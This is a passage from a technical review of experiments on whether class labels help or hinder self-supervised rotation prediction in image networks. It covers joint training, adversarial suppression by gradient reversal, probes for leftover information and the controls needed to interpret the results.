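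The hair-colour labels came from a separate collection of celebrity photographs, so the joint networks also trained on different images. The drop could come from those images rather than the label. The study also defines a label as irrelevant to the extent that transferring from it does harm, so irrelevant labels do harm by definition. A control label should be unrelated for a reason known before the experiment, as a random tint is.

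*Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) reports that seemingly unrelated extra tasks improved the analysis of synthetic road scenes, and suggests regularisation as one reason. *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) compared all combinations of three predictions about the course of business processes. On most datasets, it made little or no difference which tasks the network learned together. The study concludes that the benefit comes from complementary supervision in general rather than from a particular pairing. If the same were true of images, a gain from adding class labels would be only weak evidence that class information in particular was useful.

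### When the tasks get in each other's way

In *A Study on Representation Transfer for Few-Shot Learning*, Yu and Xie (2022) tried the same pair of tasks as Wang and colleagues on Mini-ImageNet, which has 64 training classes. Rotation accuracy on held-out images was 84.64% after training on rotation alone and 86.35% after training on rotation and class together. Both networks trained on rotated images, so the comparison is fairly clean, though it has no error bars and no control label.

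The result changed when Yu and Xie combined class, rotation and location prediction on Tiered-ImageNet, which has 351 training classes. For the location task, the network had to predict which corner of a photograph the input came from, or whether it was the whole picture. A network trained on class and location reached held-out accuracies of 60% on class and 89% on location. When rotation was added, these fell to 56% and 79%, and rotation accuracy was 87%. Yu and Xie attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity.

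Capacity may be part of the cause, but adding the rotation task also changed the images. The network now had to recognise objects and corners in pictures turned by a random angle. This makes location especially hard to predict, because a piece with sky along its left edge could be a top corner turned on its side. The three losses also had equal weights, so the class loss's share of the total weight fell from a half to a third. Training on rotated images without the rotation loss would help separate these causes.

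An earlier result in the same study shows how much the choice of inputs can affect accuracy. When Yu and Xie trained a Mini-ImageNet network on class and location using only corner pieces, class accuracy was 75.78%, compared with 81.33% when training on class alone. Adding the whole picture as a fifth location raised the joint network's class accuracy to 80.86%.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives the capacity argument a precise form. Suppose that $Z$ can hold at most $K$ bits about the image. For independent labels such as rotation and class,

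$$I(Z;A) + I(Z;C) \le K,$$

so once the budget is full, any information gained about one label costs information about the other. Labels that overlap can share bits, which raises the limit.

The representation in Yu and Xie's network probably wasn't full. Identifying one of 351 classes takes at most 8.5 bits, one of five locations 2.3 bits and one of four rotations 2 bits, a total of less than 13 bits, while the representation had 640 numbers. If the network lacked capacity, the shortage was probably in the layers that compute the representation, not in its size.

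Khan's experiments also leave room for an explanation other than the module being too small. He trained small add-on modules for a frozen language model to detect twelve emotions in text, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When all twelve labels shared one module, the score was 0.744 at the smallest size and 0.682 at the largest, which was eight times bigger. When the same total size was split among groups of similar labels, the score was above 0.80 at every size he tested. If the shared module had been too small, enlarging it should have helped. The largest shared module's score is uncertain by about 0.085 either way, but nothing in the results suggests that enlarging the module helped.

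Conflicting gradients are the obvious alternative. Let $g_A$ and $g_C$ be the gradients of the rotation and class losses on the encoder's weights, and $w$ the weight of the class loss. For a small training step, the rotation loss rises if

$$w\, g_A \cdot g_C < -\lVert g_A \rVert^2.$$

With $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_C = (-3, 1)$, a weight of 0.5 raises the rotation loss and a weight of 0.2 lowers it. Conflict is more likely to do harm once the network predicts rotations well, because $g_A$ is then small. Lowering the weight reduces the harm, but *Learning Boost by Exploiting the Auxiliary Task in Multi-task Domain* (2020) argues that only a weight of zero removes it entirely.

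Researchers often measure the cosine of the angle between the two tasks' gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine is a poor guide to whether a label is informative. In *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), it peaked early in training and then dropped markedly for both human-designed and random labels. Khan proves that in a simple linear model, a suitably scaled version of the cosine has the same sign as the correlation between two labels. But he notes that his theory covers only redundancy, the information that labels share, and not synergy. Rotation and class share no information, so a researcher who chose tasks for their overlap would never pair them.

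There is still no dependable rule for when joint training helps. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), which covers electrical resistivity, hardness and whether an alloy is amorphous, separate networks reached a lower validation loss on the numerical properties than joint ones, even though shared physics might be expected to connect the three properties. According to *Robust multi-task boosting using clustering and local ensembling* (2026), even good transfer from one task to another does not reliably predict that the two will train well together, because model size, the amount of data and optimisation also matter. This fits Yu and Xie's results, in which adding the class loss to rotation training helped even though features trained on class alone gave only 47.14% rotation accuracy.

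### Training on a label and receiving it as input

Joint training teaches the network to predict the class as well as the rotation. The alternative is to give the rotation predictor the class as an input, along with the image. These methods can have opposite effects on the encoder. Predicting the class requires the encoder to extract class information from the pixels, but supplying the class as an input makes this less necessary.

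*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with 1.5 billion parameters, placing information about each training document either before the text, as an input, or after it, as a target to predict. Ordinary training gave an average score of 46.7 on nine benchmarks. A rough rating of the document's quality gave 46.6 as an input and 47.1 as a target, while the document's web address gave 47.7 as an input and 46.8 as a target. The differences are small, but they suggest that how useful a label is in one role doesn't determine how useful it is in the other.

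Giving a model labels during training can also weaken its ability to infer them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with metadata at the start of each document were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from short prompts, but caught up when prompts were longer.

In these language-model studies, the label is usually a training aid. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that speeds up training by as much as 33% and drops the labels near the end of training, so the finished model works without them. Fan and colleagues also tested their models without real labels. But estimating $H(A \mid X, C)$ requires giving the predictor the true class at test time as well as during training.

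### Why the loss gap does not measure synergy

In Appendix D of their paper, Wang and colleagues propose a way to measure the synergy, $H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, C)$. A network's cross-entropy loss is an upper estimate of the corresponding entropy, and a good network's loss is close to that entropy. They would therefore train one network to predict $A$ from $X$ and another to predict it from $X$ and $C$, then subtract the second loss from the first. This is sound in principle, although the difference between two upper estimates can be too high or too low. They then say their experiment did "exactly" this, and use the gap in rotation loss between the baseline and joint training as the measure.

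But the jointly trained rotation head predicts from $Z$, which the encoder computes from $X$ alone, without $C$, so its expected loss on new images cannot fall below $H(A \mid X)$. The baseline has the same lower bound. With ideal training, both would reach it and the gap would be zero, however large the synergy.

In the earlier example, the "image" shows only the sum of one of four rotations and one of ten classes. The best possible rotation loss is about 1.74 bits both in the baseline and after joint training, because no encoder can recover information that the sum does not contain. The gap is therefore zero, although the synergy is 1.74 bits.

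The gap can also be positive when there is no synergy. In the version of the two-coin example where the image also shows the class, the synergy given the image is zero. If the baseline encoder keeps only the sum, and joint training makes it keep the class too, the gap is 0.5 bit. This gap measures how much joint training improved the representation, not how much the class adds to the image.

Two further suggestions in the appendix would make the estimate worse. One is to use accuracies instead of losses, but accuracies are not in bits and ignore how confident the predictions are. The other is to train briefly on a small subset, because the gap appears early. An early gap may reflect only faster learning. When Fan and colleagues gave a language model both the web address and a fine-grained quality score, it learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as a model trained without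 either. A small subset is also easier to memorise, and memorisation can push the training loss below the true entropy.

Khan's analysis shows how joint training treats synergy. For independent labels,

$$I(A;C \mid Z) = I(Z;A,C) - I(Z;A) - I(Z;C).$$

The left side is the synergy that remains given the representation. The right side is the information $Z$ contains about the two labels as a pair, minus what it contains about each separately. Separate heads cannot use this difference. For example, if $Z$ is the sum of the two coins, it contains 1.5 bits about the pair but only 0.5 bit about each coin, which leaves 0.5 bit that the heads cannot use. Joint training lowers its total loss by making each label readable on its own, which tends to remove synergy from the representation.

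A direct test is to compare two rotation predictors, only one of which receives the true class, as conditional V-information does. Retraining the encoder with each predictor would estimate what the class adds to the image. Running the comparison on the frozen baseline and jointly trained encoders would help explain a gain from joint training. If the gain came from class information that the baseline encoder lacked, supplying the class should lower the rotation loss more for the baseline encoder than for the jointly trained one. If supplying the class barely helped either encoder, the gain probably came from one of the side effects.

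## Removing class information by adversarial training

In the suppression arm, the class head acts as an adversary to the encoder, which learns to make it fail.

### Two opposed objectives

Let $\theta$ be the encoder's weights, $\psi$ the rotation head's and $\phi$ the adversary's. Training pursues two objectives at once:

$$\min_{\phi}\; L_{\text{cls}}(\theta,\phi), \qquad \min_{\theta,\psi}\; \big[\,L_{\text{rot}}(\theta,\psi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{cls}}(\theta,\phi)\,\big].$$

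Researchers call this a min-max game because the adversary minimises the same class loss that the encoder maximises. The positive number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the class loss affects the encoder.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) places a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation on unchanged when the network makes a prediction, and multiplies the class gradient by $-\lambda$ when gradients flow back during training. The adversary therefore learns to predict the class while the encoder learns to make that prediction harder, and a single training step updates both. Without this layer, training the whole network to minimise $L_{\text{rot}} - \lambda L_{\text{cls}}$ would teach the adversary to give wrong answers, so its failure would not be evidence that the representation lacks class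 information.

They wanted a classifier trained on one collection of images to work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. Accuracy rose from 57.49% to 81.49% for a network trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended into colour photographs. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 because the adversary gives the encoder a noisy signal early in training.

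They also describe a variant that trains the encoder on flipped labels. With two classes, the encoder learns to make the adversary predict the wrong class, instead of learning to raise the adversary's loss on the right one. If the adversary gives the right class a probability of $p$, the training signal is proportional to $1-p$ with gradient reversal and to $p$ with flipped labels. At $p = 0.99$, these values are 0.01 and 0.99. Flipped labels can therefore help early in training, when the classes are easy to tell apart, though Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from them.

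Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 9$ and a single linear layer as the adversary. They chose a value at which the effect on rotation was visible, as they did with the weight of 0.5 for joint training. A weight this large can dominate training. Going from guessing to perfect rotation prediction lowers the encoder's objective by about 1.39, while reducing the adversary's probability for the right class from 0.1 (guessing) to 0.001 lowers it by about 41.

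### One update in numbers

Suppose the representation is a single number, $m$ for every horse and $-m$ for every truck. The adversary has one weight, $v$, and assigns the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-vm})$. Both $m$ and $v$ start at 1, so this probability starts at 0.73. This example leaves out the rotation loss and uses $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.5.

The adversary's error is $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. Its update raises $v$ by $0.5 \times 0.27 \times m$, to about 1.13. Joint training would raise $m$ by the same amount, which would move the classes further apart. Gradient reversal instead lowers $m$ to about 0.87. The probability of the right class is still 0.73 after the update, because the two changes almost cancel.

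After five updates, $v$ has risen to about 1.50 and $m$ has fallen to about 0.02, which gives horses and trucks almost the same value. Because $v$ is still positive, the next update pushes $m$ below zero, to about $-0.34$. Horses now have negative values and trucks positive ones, so the adversary misclassifies every image, although a new classifier could separate the classes perfectly. The adversary's updates then lower $v$ until its predictions are correct again, and the cycle repeats. With very small steps, $m^2 + v^2$ stays constant and the point $(m, v)$ keeps circling the origin, while larger steps make it spiral outwards.

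In a real network, the rotation loss and other parts of training can damp this cycle. But the example shows why an adversary's poor accuracy is not evidence that the class information is gone, and why the result can depend on when training stops.

### What the adversary can miss

Even an adversary that keeps up with the encoder detects only some kinds of information. If it is always the best predictor in its family $\mathcal{V}$, its loss equals $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$, and the encoder's objective becomes

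$$L_{\text{rot}} + \lambda\, I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C) - \text{constant}.$$

The penalty therefore applies only to class information that this family of predictors can use. A linear adversary cannot detect a class that depends on whether two features have the same sign, as in the crater example, but a classifier with one hidden layer can.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the rotation head has a hidden layer and the adversary does not, so the encoder could keep class information in a form that the rotation head can use but the adversary can't. If it did, good rotation accuracy after suppression would not be evidence that the network can predict rotation without class information.

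### How much information survives

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment, or whether it mentioned another user, while suppressing information about the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels came from a model that used location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Each trait had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

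During training, the adversary's accuracy settled near 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. For the sentiment network, the adversary identified race with 49.0% accuracy and the new classifier with 56.0%. On tweets left out of the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. Accuracy was 64.5% without adversarial training, so the training had removed some but not all of the information about race.

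Across four combinations of task and trait, new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1% when predicting the trait. Adversarial training barely lowered the score for gender, from 60.1% to 58.5%. New classifiers could also predict the traits from the tweets used for adversarial training, so overfitting does not explain why the traits remained predictable. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced this leakage in some settings, but none eliminated it.

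In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) ran a similar test on medical records, images and text. They too gave the new classifier the same architecture as the adversary. The table shows five of their seven cases.

| Target task | Suppressed label | Target accuracy, before → after | Label accuracy, before → after | Label accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
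| Gender from a face | Race | 90.38% → 90.15% | 62.18% → 53.28% | 42.52% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 91.41% → 90.84% | 31.03% → 12.56% | 1.37% |
| Mortality index from medical records | Age group | 84.33% → 80.16% | 32.52% → 32.00% | 16.00% |
| Author's age from a tweet | Author | 76.22% → 57.97% | 38.46% → 34.27% | 6.93% |
| Person from a picture of the head | Whether two heads come from the same photo | 77.34% → 52.02% | 87.95% → 69.96% | 68.50% |

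Accuracy in predicting the label fell close to the guessing rate only in the last case, where performance on the target task dropped by 25 percentage points. With medical records and tweets, performance on the target task also dropped, although the label could still be predicted almost as well as before.

Song and Shmatikov then strengthened the probe by training an extra layer to convert each suppressed representation into something closer to that of an unsuppressed network, and training the classifier on the result. Accuracy rose from 12.56% to 19.71% for the type of scene, and from 53.28% to 59.38% for race, close to the original 62.18%. The conversion cannot add information about the image, so the suppressed representation must have held this information in a less usable form.

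*Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) reports similar results for skin-lesion image networks that used gradient reversal to hide which of two collections an image came from. On one of these networks, two linear probes had AUROCs of about 0.72 and a random forest had 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight scoring methods that did not train a probe averaged about 0.41, so a check based on them would have missed the remaining information.

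In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity while suppressing attributes such as tissue type. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which they took as a sign that the encoder had suppressed the attributes. But an adversary can fail while the information remains, and they note, citing earlier work, that a representation may leak such information even after stronger adversarial training.

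Another approach is to remove the information from the input. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used artificial job applications and nine text encoders to compare this with adversarial training. They measured the difference between the distributions of men's and women's scores, where zero means none. It was 0.034 to 0.160 after adversarial training on the original biographies, and 0.012 to 0.031 when they removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, without an adversary. A classifier could still identify gender from the edited biographies with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy. Object class would be even harder to remove from a photograph, since it is not confined to a few pixels.

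### Damage to the rest of the representation

A stronger penalty does not reliably remove more information. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment network, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 increased the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%. At $\lambda = 5$, the network failed to learn sentiment and stayed at 50% accuracy. With ten adversaries, the main task also became impossible to train.

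Song and Shmatikov found an equally sharp collapse when they suppressed identity in the first layer of a network that recognises gender from faces. Gender accuracy fell by 1.66 percentage points at a weight of 0.5, by 4.48 at 0.75 and by 45.25 at 1. The unsuppressed network scored 98.77%, so accuracy at the largest weight was about 53.5%, the same as always guessing the more common gender. Someone who tried only one weight might conclude either that recognising gender depends on identity or that it hardly does, depending on the weight they chose.

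In *Reducing Overlearning through Disentangled Representations by Suppressing Unknown Tasks*, Panwar, Tater and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise simple shapes in artificial images. A new classifier could identify the background as white, black or coloured with 92.05% accuracy. Suppressing the background information with gradient reversal reduced the classifier's accuracy to 44.35%. The three backgrounds were equally common, so guessing gives 33.3% and some information probably remained. Panwar and colleagues later report 87.06% accuracy after suppression with true labels, without explaining the difference. The two figures may come from different methods, since the researchers also tested a plain negative loss.

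They then replaced the true background labels with random ones, redrawn for every batch. Accuracy on the background fell to 33.37%, lower than either figure for true labels. The adversary could not have learned anything about backgrounds from random labels, so this drop must come from a more general effect of the training.

Panwar and colleagues' explanation is that random labels with three values suppress every possible three-class task. This cannot be literally true, because any network that still recognises the shapes can sort them into circles, triangles and everything else, which is a three-class task. The reversed gradients seem more likely to degrade whatever features training on the target task does not preserve. Whatever the mechanism, a fall in a probe's accuracy does not show that the adversary specifically removed information about the label being probed.

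### When the class and the target share features

Some damage is unavoidable, however good the method. If the representation contains no information about the class, then

$$I(Z;A) \le I(Z;A \mid C) \le H(A \mid C).$$

If adversarial training removes all class information, the representation can hold no more information about the target than remains unknown once the class is known. Paul and colleagues likewise note that a fully invariant representation is incompatible with an optimal predictor if the class and the target are dependent.

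Song and Shmatikov's scenes are an extreme case because the type of scene, such as a kitchen or a beach, almost determines the target, which is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Removing all information about the type of scene would leave almost nothing to predict from. Yet they report a correlation of only 0.052 between the two labels, which is hard to reconcile with this. Knowing who wrote a tweet also usually determines the author's age, which may be why performance on that task dropped so much.

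Rotation is independent of class, so $H(A \mid C)$ is the full 2 bits and the inequality does not force any loss of information about rotation. Hiding the class can still remove such information if the same features carry both. Suppose an image of the two coins shows only the sum $A + C$. A sum of 0 means that both coins are 0, and a sum of 2 means that both are 1. To hide $C$, the encoder has to treat these two sums alike, which reduces the information about the target $A$ from 0.5 bit to zero. The head loses this information even though it never used the class to work out the target, only a feature that carried information about both.

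If the image also shows $C$ separately, removing the class does no harm, because the encoder can output $A$ alone. Photographs probably fall between these cases. Legs under a body suggest both an animal and an upright picture, but a network may find other evidence of the angle that gives little information about the class.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes a label using a method that penalises statistical dependence on it. The experiment varies how strongly one feature depends on the label and keeps two others independent of it. After removal, the label could be predicted only at chance at every level of dependence. The first feature became harder to recover as its dependence on the label increased, while the independent features remained almost perfectly recoverable. The imperfect removal that adversarial training usually achieves is unlikely to be so selective.

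Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, used features from existing networks to identify the type of brain MRI scan across 17 datasets. They tried four ways of removing information about which dataset a scan came from, including adversarial training, and none improved accuracy on a new dataset. Most of the networks represented the difference between scan types differently for each dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the scan type.

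The same trade-off applies to methods that edit the representations of already trained models. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) find in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that nonlinear probes can still recover information that existing methods are meant to remove, and that removing more of it makes the representation less useful for other tasks.

### The minimum checks

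After training, researchers should freeze the encoder and train a new probe that is stronger than the adversary. For rotation, the probe should be at least as flexible as the rotation head, so that it can detect any class information the head could use. Many studies skip this step. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) observes that claims to have removed scanner or hospital information often come without any measurement of what remains. Song and Shmatikov found far more leakage than an earlier study that had measured it with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary.

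Checking whether class information has been removed requires training a new probe, because one trained on the original features may fail only because the features have changed. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) tests old probes trained to identify the hospital where a brain scan was taken. Their accuracy fell from 0.92 on raw image slices to between 0.33 and 0.45 on slices processed to remove hospital differences, although the hospital could still be decoded. Simply blurring the images lowered an old probe's accuracy to 0.07, the same as that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

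A very flexible probe also needs controls. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cites the warning that such a probe may pick up labels even if the model has no useful representation of them. Two controls are to train the same probe on shuffled labels and to train it on an untrained encoder. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe classifies 34% of images correctly even with an untrained encoder, so with an encoder free of class information, its accuracy would have to be well below that, at about 10%, which is chance.

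The second check is to repeat the procedure with an irrelevant label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this could be the random tint proposed as a control for joint training. The tint is unrelated to the rotation angle, so if suppressing it with the same adversary and weight lowers rotation accuracy as much as suppressing the class does, the drop from suppressing the class is not evidence that class information matters. A new probe should confirm that information about the tint fell. As with joint training, the control is imperfect because a tint is probably easier to remove than a class. Luu and Tuchinov used a different control, an untrained network of the same shape as their adversarially trained one. This accounts for the effect of passing features through extra layers, but not for the effect of adversarial training.

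Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment with several random seeds for both the encoder and the probe. Elazar and Goldberg ran their sentiment experiment ten times and trained a new race classifier on each encoder. At least nine of the ten classifiers agreed on 946 of about 10,000 tweets, compared with roughly 215 expected from independent guessing. Their shared answer was right for 776 of the 946, so the leak recurred across runs. Because min-max training can oscillate, it is also worth probing each encoder at several points near the end of training.

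## The rotation experiment and what it shows

Wang and colleagues compared the three arms on the photo datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet-200. They repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a deeper encoder and tried joint training with two other transformations that they considered intrinsically hard to predict.

### Six comparisons

| Target task | Images | Encoder | Epochs | Batch size | Arms |
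|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 512 | All three |
| Rotation | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 512 | All three |
| Rotation | Tiny-ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 100 | 256 | All three |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 200 (curves end at 100) | 256 | All three |
| Horizontal flip | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 512 | Baseline and joint training |
| Blur (four degrees) | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 200 | 512 | Baseline and joint training |

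The target-task head had two layers and the class head had one. The class loss had a weight of 0.5 in joint training and 9 in adversarial suppression. For rotation, the program took random 32-pixel crops and mirrored half of them before rotating them. Random mirroring would have made the labels for horizontal flipping meaningless, so for the last two tasks the program instead cropped part of each photograph and enlarged it to full size.

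Joint training gave slightly higher rotation accuracy than the baseline. Suppression lowered it by a larger margin, though the network still had what Wang and colleagues call "nontrivial" accuracy. Adding class information helped little with horizontal flipping or blur. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against epoch and describe the differences in words, so readers have to estimate the size of the gain from the curves.

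### Accuracy on the training images

These curves all show accuracy on the training images. A network can predict the angle of a training image correctly by memorising the image and its original orientation, which requires no class information and does not help with new images.

Some evidence suggests that such memorising happens. Wang and colleagues point out that the angle of some pictures, such as those of frogs and aeroplanes, cannot be uniquely determined. Yet their ResNet-18 got 99.98% of training rotations right on undistorted CIFAR-10 images. If the angle is ambiguous in some of those pictures, the network either memorised them or found cues that people miss.

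Random crops and mirroring make memorising harder. In a separate run with both, the same architecture reached 97.71% on the training images. That run also used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights, which discourages memorising) of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, 500 times the $10^{-6}$ used in the class experiment.

Suppressing class information could plausibly make it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Features that identify a particular photograph also determine its class, because each photograph has only one, so an adversary that penalises class information penalises those features too. Training accuracy could then fall even if the network predicted the rotation of new images as well as before.

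Held-out accuracy, meaning accuracy on images kept out of training, would settle this and is easy to measure. Deng and colleagues rotate each test image to all four angles and count how many the network identifies correctly. But they trained every network on rotation and class together, so they have no rotation-only baseline. Yu and Xie's Mini-ImageNet experiment has one, and adding the class loss improved held-out accuracy there, which makes the slight gain in the joint-training arm easier to believe. They didn't test suppression, so the drop in the suppression arm lacks similar support.

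### Could the differences be noise?

Wang and colleagues give no error bars. In the required NeurIPS checklist, they explain that the differences are often large and that "the exact performance is not the primary concern of this work". This is a fair reason to omit error bars for the drop under suppression, but a poor one for the gain, which they call slight. Networks trained from different random starting weights usually differ a little in accuracy, and a single run per arm cannot show by how much.

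The four rotation comparisons partly make up for this. If the class loss had no effect, the three arms would differ only by chance and all six orderings would be equally likely. The chance of suppression scoring lowest and joint training highest in all four comparisons would then be $(1/6)^4$, or 1 in 1,296. The chance of joint training giving an improvement in all four would be 1 in 16.

These odds make the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that the effects would show. Even so, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The more serious doubt is whether the drop comes from losing class information or from some other effect of suppression on the encoder.

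### Why the drop is larger than the gain

Rotation training may have already found most of the useful class information, which would explain why adding labels produced only a small gain and suppressing class information produced a large drop. This explanation fits the theory, but two features of the design would produce the same asymmetry.

The ceiling on accuracy leaves less room for gains than for losses. If the CIFAR-10 baseline is near the 97.71% of the separate run, joint training can add at most 2.3 percentage points, while suppression can remove 72.7 before the network is only guessing. The ceiling matters less on Tiny-ImageNet, where the plot's scale only goes up to about 70%. A gain there is more informative than one on CIFAR-10, where the baseline has almost nothing left to learn about its training images.

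The other is the weight of the class loss, which is 18 times larger in suppression than in joint training. Let $g_A$ and $g_C$ again be the gradients of the rotation and class losses on the encoder's weights. Suppose they have equal length and are perpendicular, so that a small step along one does nothing for the other. The combined gradient is $g_A + 0.5\,g_C$ in joint training and $g_A - 9\,g_C$ in suppression. The share of its length that points along the rotation gradient is

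$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

Many training procedures rescale each update to roughly the same size. With such a procedure, a step in the suppression arm would move the encoder only 11% as far in the direction that improves rotation as a step in the baseline. A step in joint training would move it 89% as far. Suppression would therefore slow rotation learning even if the second label had nothing to do with rotation. These percentages are only illustrative because real gradients are neither perpendicular nor equally long, but a weight of 9 gives the class loss a great deal of influence over training whatever the label means.

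A fairer comparison of the two directions would use the same weight for both, or several weights for each. Equal weights would not guarantee equal changes in class information, so the researchers would have to measure those changes too. The ratio of drop to gain has no meaning beyond the chosen weights of 0.5 and 9.

Two general effects could explain the whole rotation result without any role for class information in particular. Learning any true label might improve the features slightly, and any strong adversarial loss might damage them. Together, these effects would also produce a small gain and a larger drop. An arm with an irrelevant label, such as the random tint proposed earlier, would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues report no such arm.

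### What the remaining accuracy could come from

Wang and colleagues say some accuracy remains after suppression because factors other than class, such as style, can also help predict the angle. The object's intrinsic orientation, which they mention in a footnote on a different point, may be another such factor. The remaining accuracy could also come from class information that suppression didn't remove.

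Style cues, such as the position of the sky or the direction of the light, can reveal the angle whatever the object is. The adversary penalises some of these cues because they also hint at the class. For example, a blue background suggests a ship or an aeroplane. Cues that all classes share are the most likely to remain.

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) added a small arrow to each CIFAR-10 image before rotating it, so that the arrow gave away the angle. A linear classifier trained on the resulting features recognised objects with 17.8% accuracy, compared with 81.8% after rotation training on clean images. When they instead shifted the colour channels, which spreads a directional cue over the whole image, object accuracy was 19.3%. The network could predict the angle from the added cue, so it had little reason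 to learn about objects, even though no adversary was trying to hide the class. These results show that a shortcut can replace object features when predicting rotation, but because the researchers added the cues themselves, they don't show to what extent natural photographs contain shortcuts. In larger photographs, Minderer and colleagues found that watermarks and logos reveal the angle.

**Intrinsic orientation.** The way an object points in the rotated picture is the way it pointed when photographed plus the applied turn. In quarter turns,

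$$\text{apparent orientation} = \text{intrinsic orientation} + A \pmod 4.$$

If 90% of objects stood upright in front of the camera, a network could treat the apparent orientation as the applied rotation and be right 90% of the time. It would still have to identify the object's top, but legs or wheels may be enough for that. Legs narrow the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the six animals, so the adversary would penalise a leg detector, though probably less than it would penalise a feature found only in horses.

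The rotation head may have used class information that the adversary missed, either because the head's hidden layer could use information that a linear adversary could not detect, or because the adversary did not keep up with changes in the encoder.

The experiment doesn't show which of these three explanations is right, because it measures only rotation accuracy and all three predict that some of it will remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gets 70% of angles right after suppression. It might be right on 60% of pictures and at chance (25%) on the rest, since $0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. Those 60% could be the pictures with a visible sky, the pictures with legs at the bottom, or the pictures whose class the encoder had hidden from the adversary. A mixture of the three could also give 70%, and so could memorising, because this is training accuracy.

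A new probe would at least test the third explanation. Wang and colleagues do not report one for the suppressed encoders, but its score could be compared with their other results. A linear probe classified 57.32% of test images correctly after ordinary rotation training with crops and mirroring, and 34% with an untrained encoder. Guessing would give 10%. If the new probe scored near 57%, suppression would have failed, and the remaining rotation accuracy would need no special explanation. A score near 34% would mean that suppression had removed roughly as much class information as rotation training adds, but left what an untrained network provides. Only a score near 10%, preferably from a probe with a hidden layer, would rule out missed class information and leave style, orientation and memorising as possible explanations.

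The drop in rotation accuracy is ambiguous too, because some features are clues to both the class and the angle. Minderer and colleagues mention that dogs' eyes offer an easy solution to the training task and are also useful for later recognition. Suppressing the class would probably weaken such a feature, which could lower rotation accuracy even if the network had never used the eyes to identify the animal as a dog.

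Gidaris and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence that features other than class contribute to predicting rotation. In their learning curves, a new classifier's accuracy at recognising objects levelled off early in rotation training. Whatever the network learned about rotation after that came with little further improvement in object accuracy.

### The comparison with flipping and blur

Adding the class loss improved rotation prediction but hardly improved the prediction of horizontal flipping or blur. This difference is the best evidence in the experiment. If the class loss helped rotation only because extra supervision improves features in general, or because a larger gradient speeds up learning, the other two tasks should have improved as well. They had plenty of room to improve, since their training loss was still high at the end, with or without the class loss.

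The theory predicts this contrast. It also predicts a gain for vertical flipping, but Wang and colleagues did not train that task with a class loss. That experiment would have been a good test, because the prediction is clear and could have proved wrong.

They conjecture that the class helps with rotation and vertical flipping because these move pixels around the whole image, while greyscale and colour inversion only change pixel values. This can't be the full explanation, because horizontal flipping and jigsaw scrambling also move pixels, and neither gave features clearly better than an untrained encoder's.

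However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of class information. If almost nothing in a photograph reveals whether someone has mirrored it, better features of any kind will not help, so neither a general benefit of supervision nor a benefit of class information would show up. In a convincing control task, better general features would improve performance but class information would not.

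Blur comes closer to that. The plotted accuracies run from roughly 30% to 60%, so the network did better than the 25% expected from guessing but still had a lot left to learn. However, the enlarged crops may have spoiled this control. Enlarging part of a 32-pixel photograph blurs it, and smaller pieces end up blurrier. The network then had to separate the blur added by the task from the blur caused by the crop, which may be impossible for some images however good the features are. Rotation didn't have this problem because its images went through ordinary crops.

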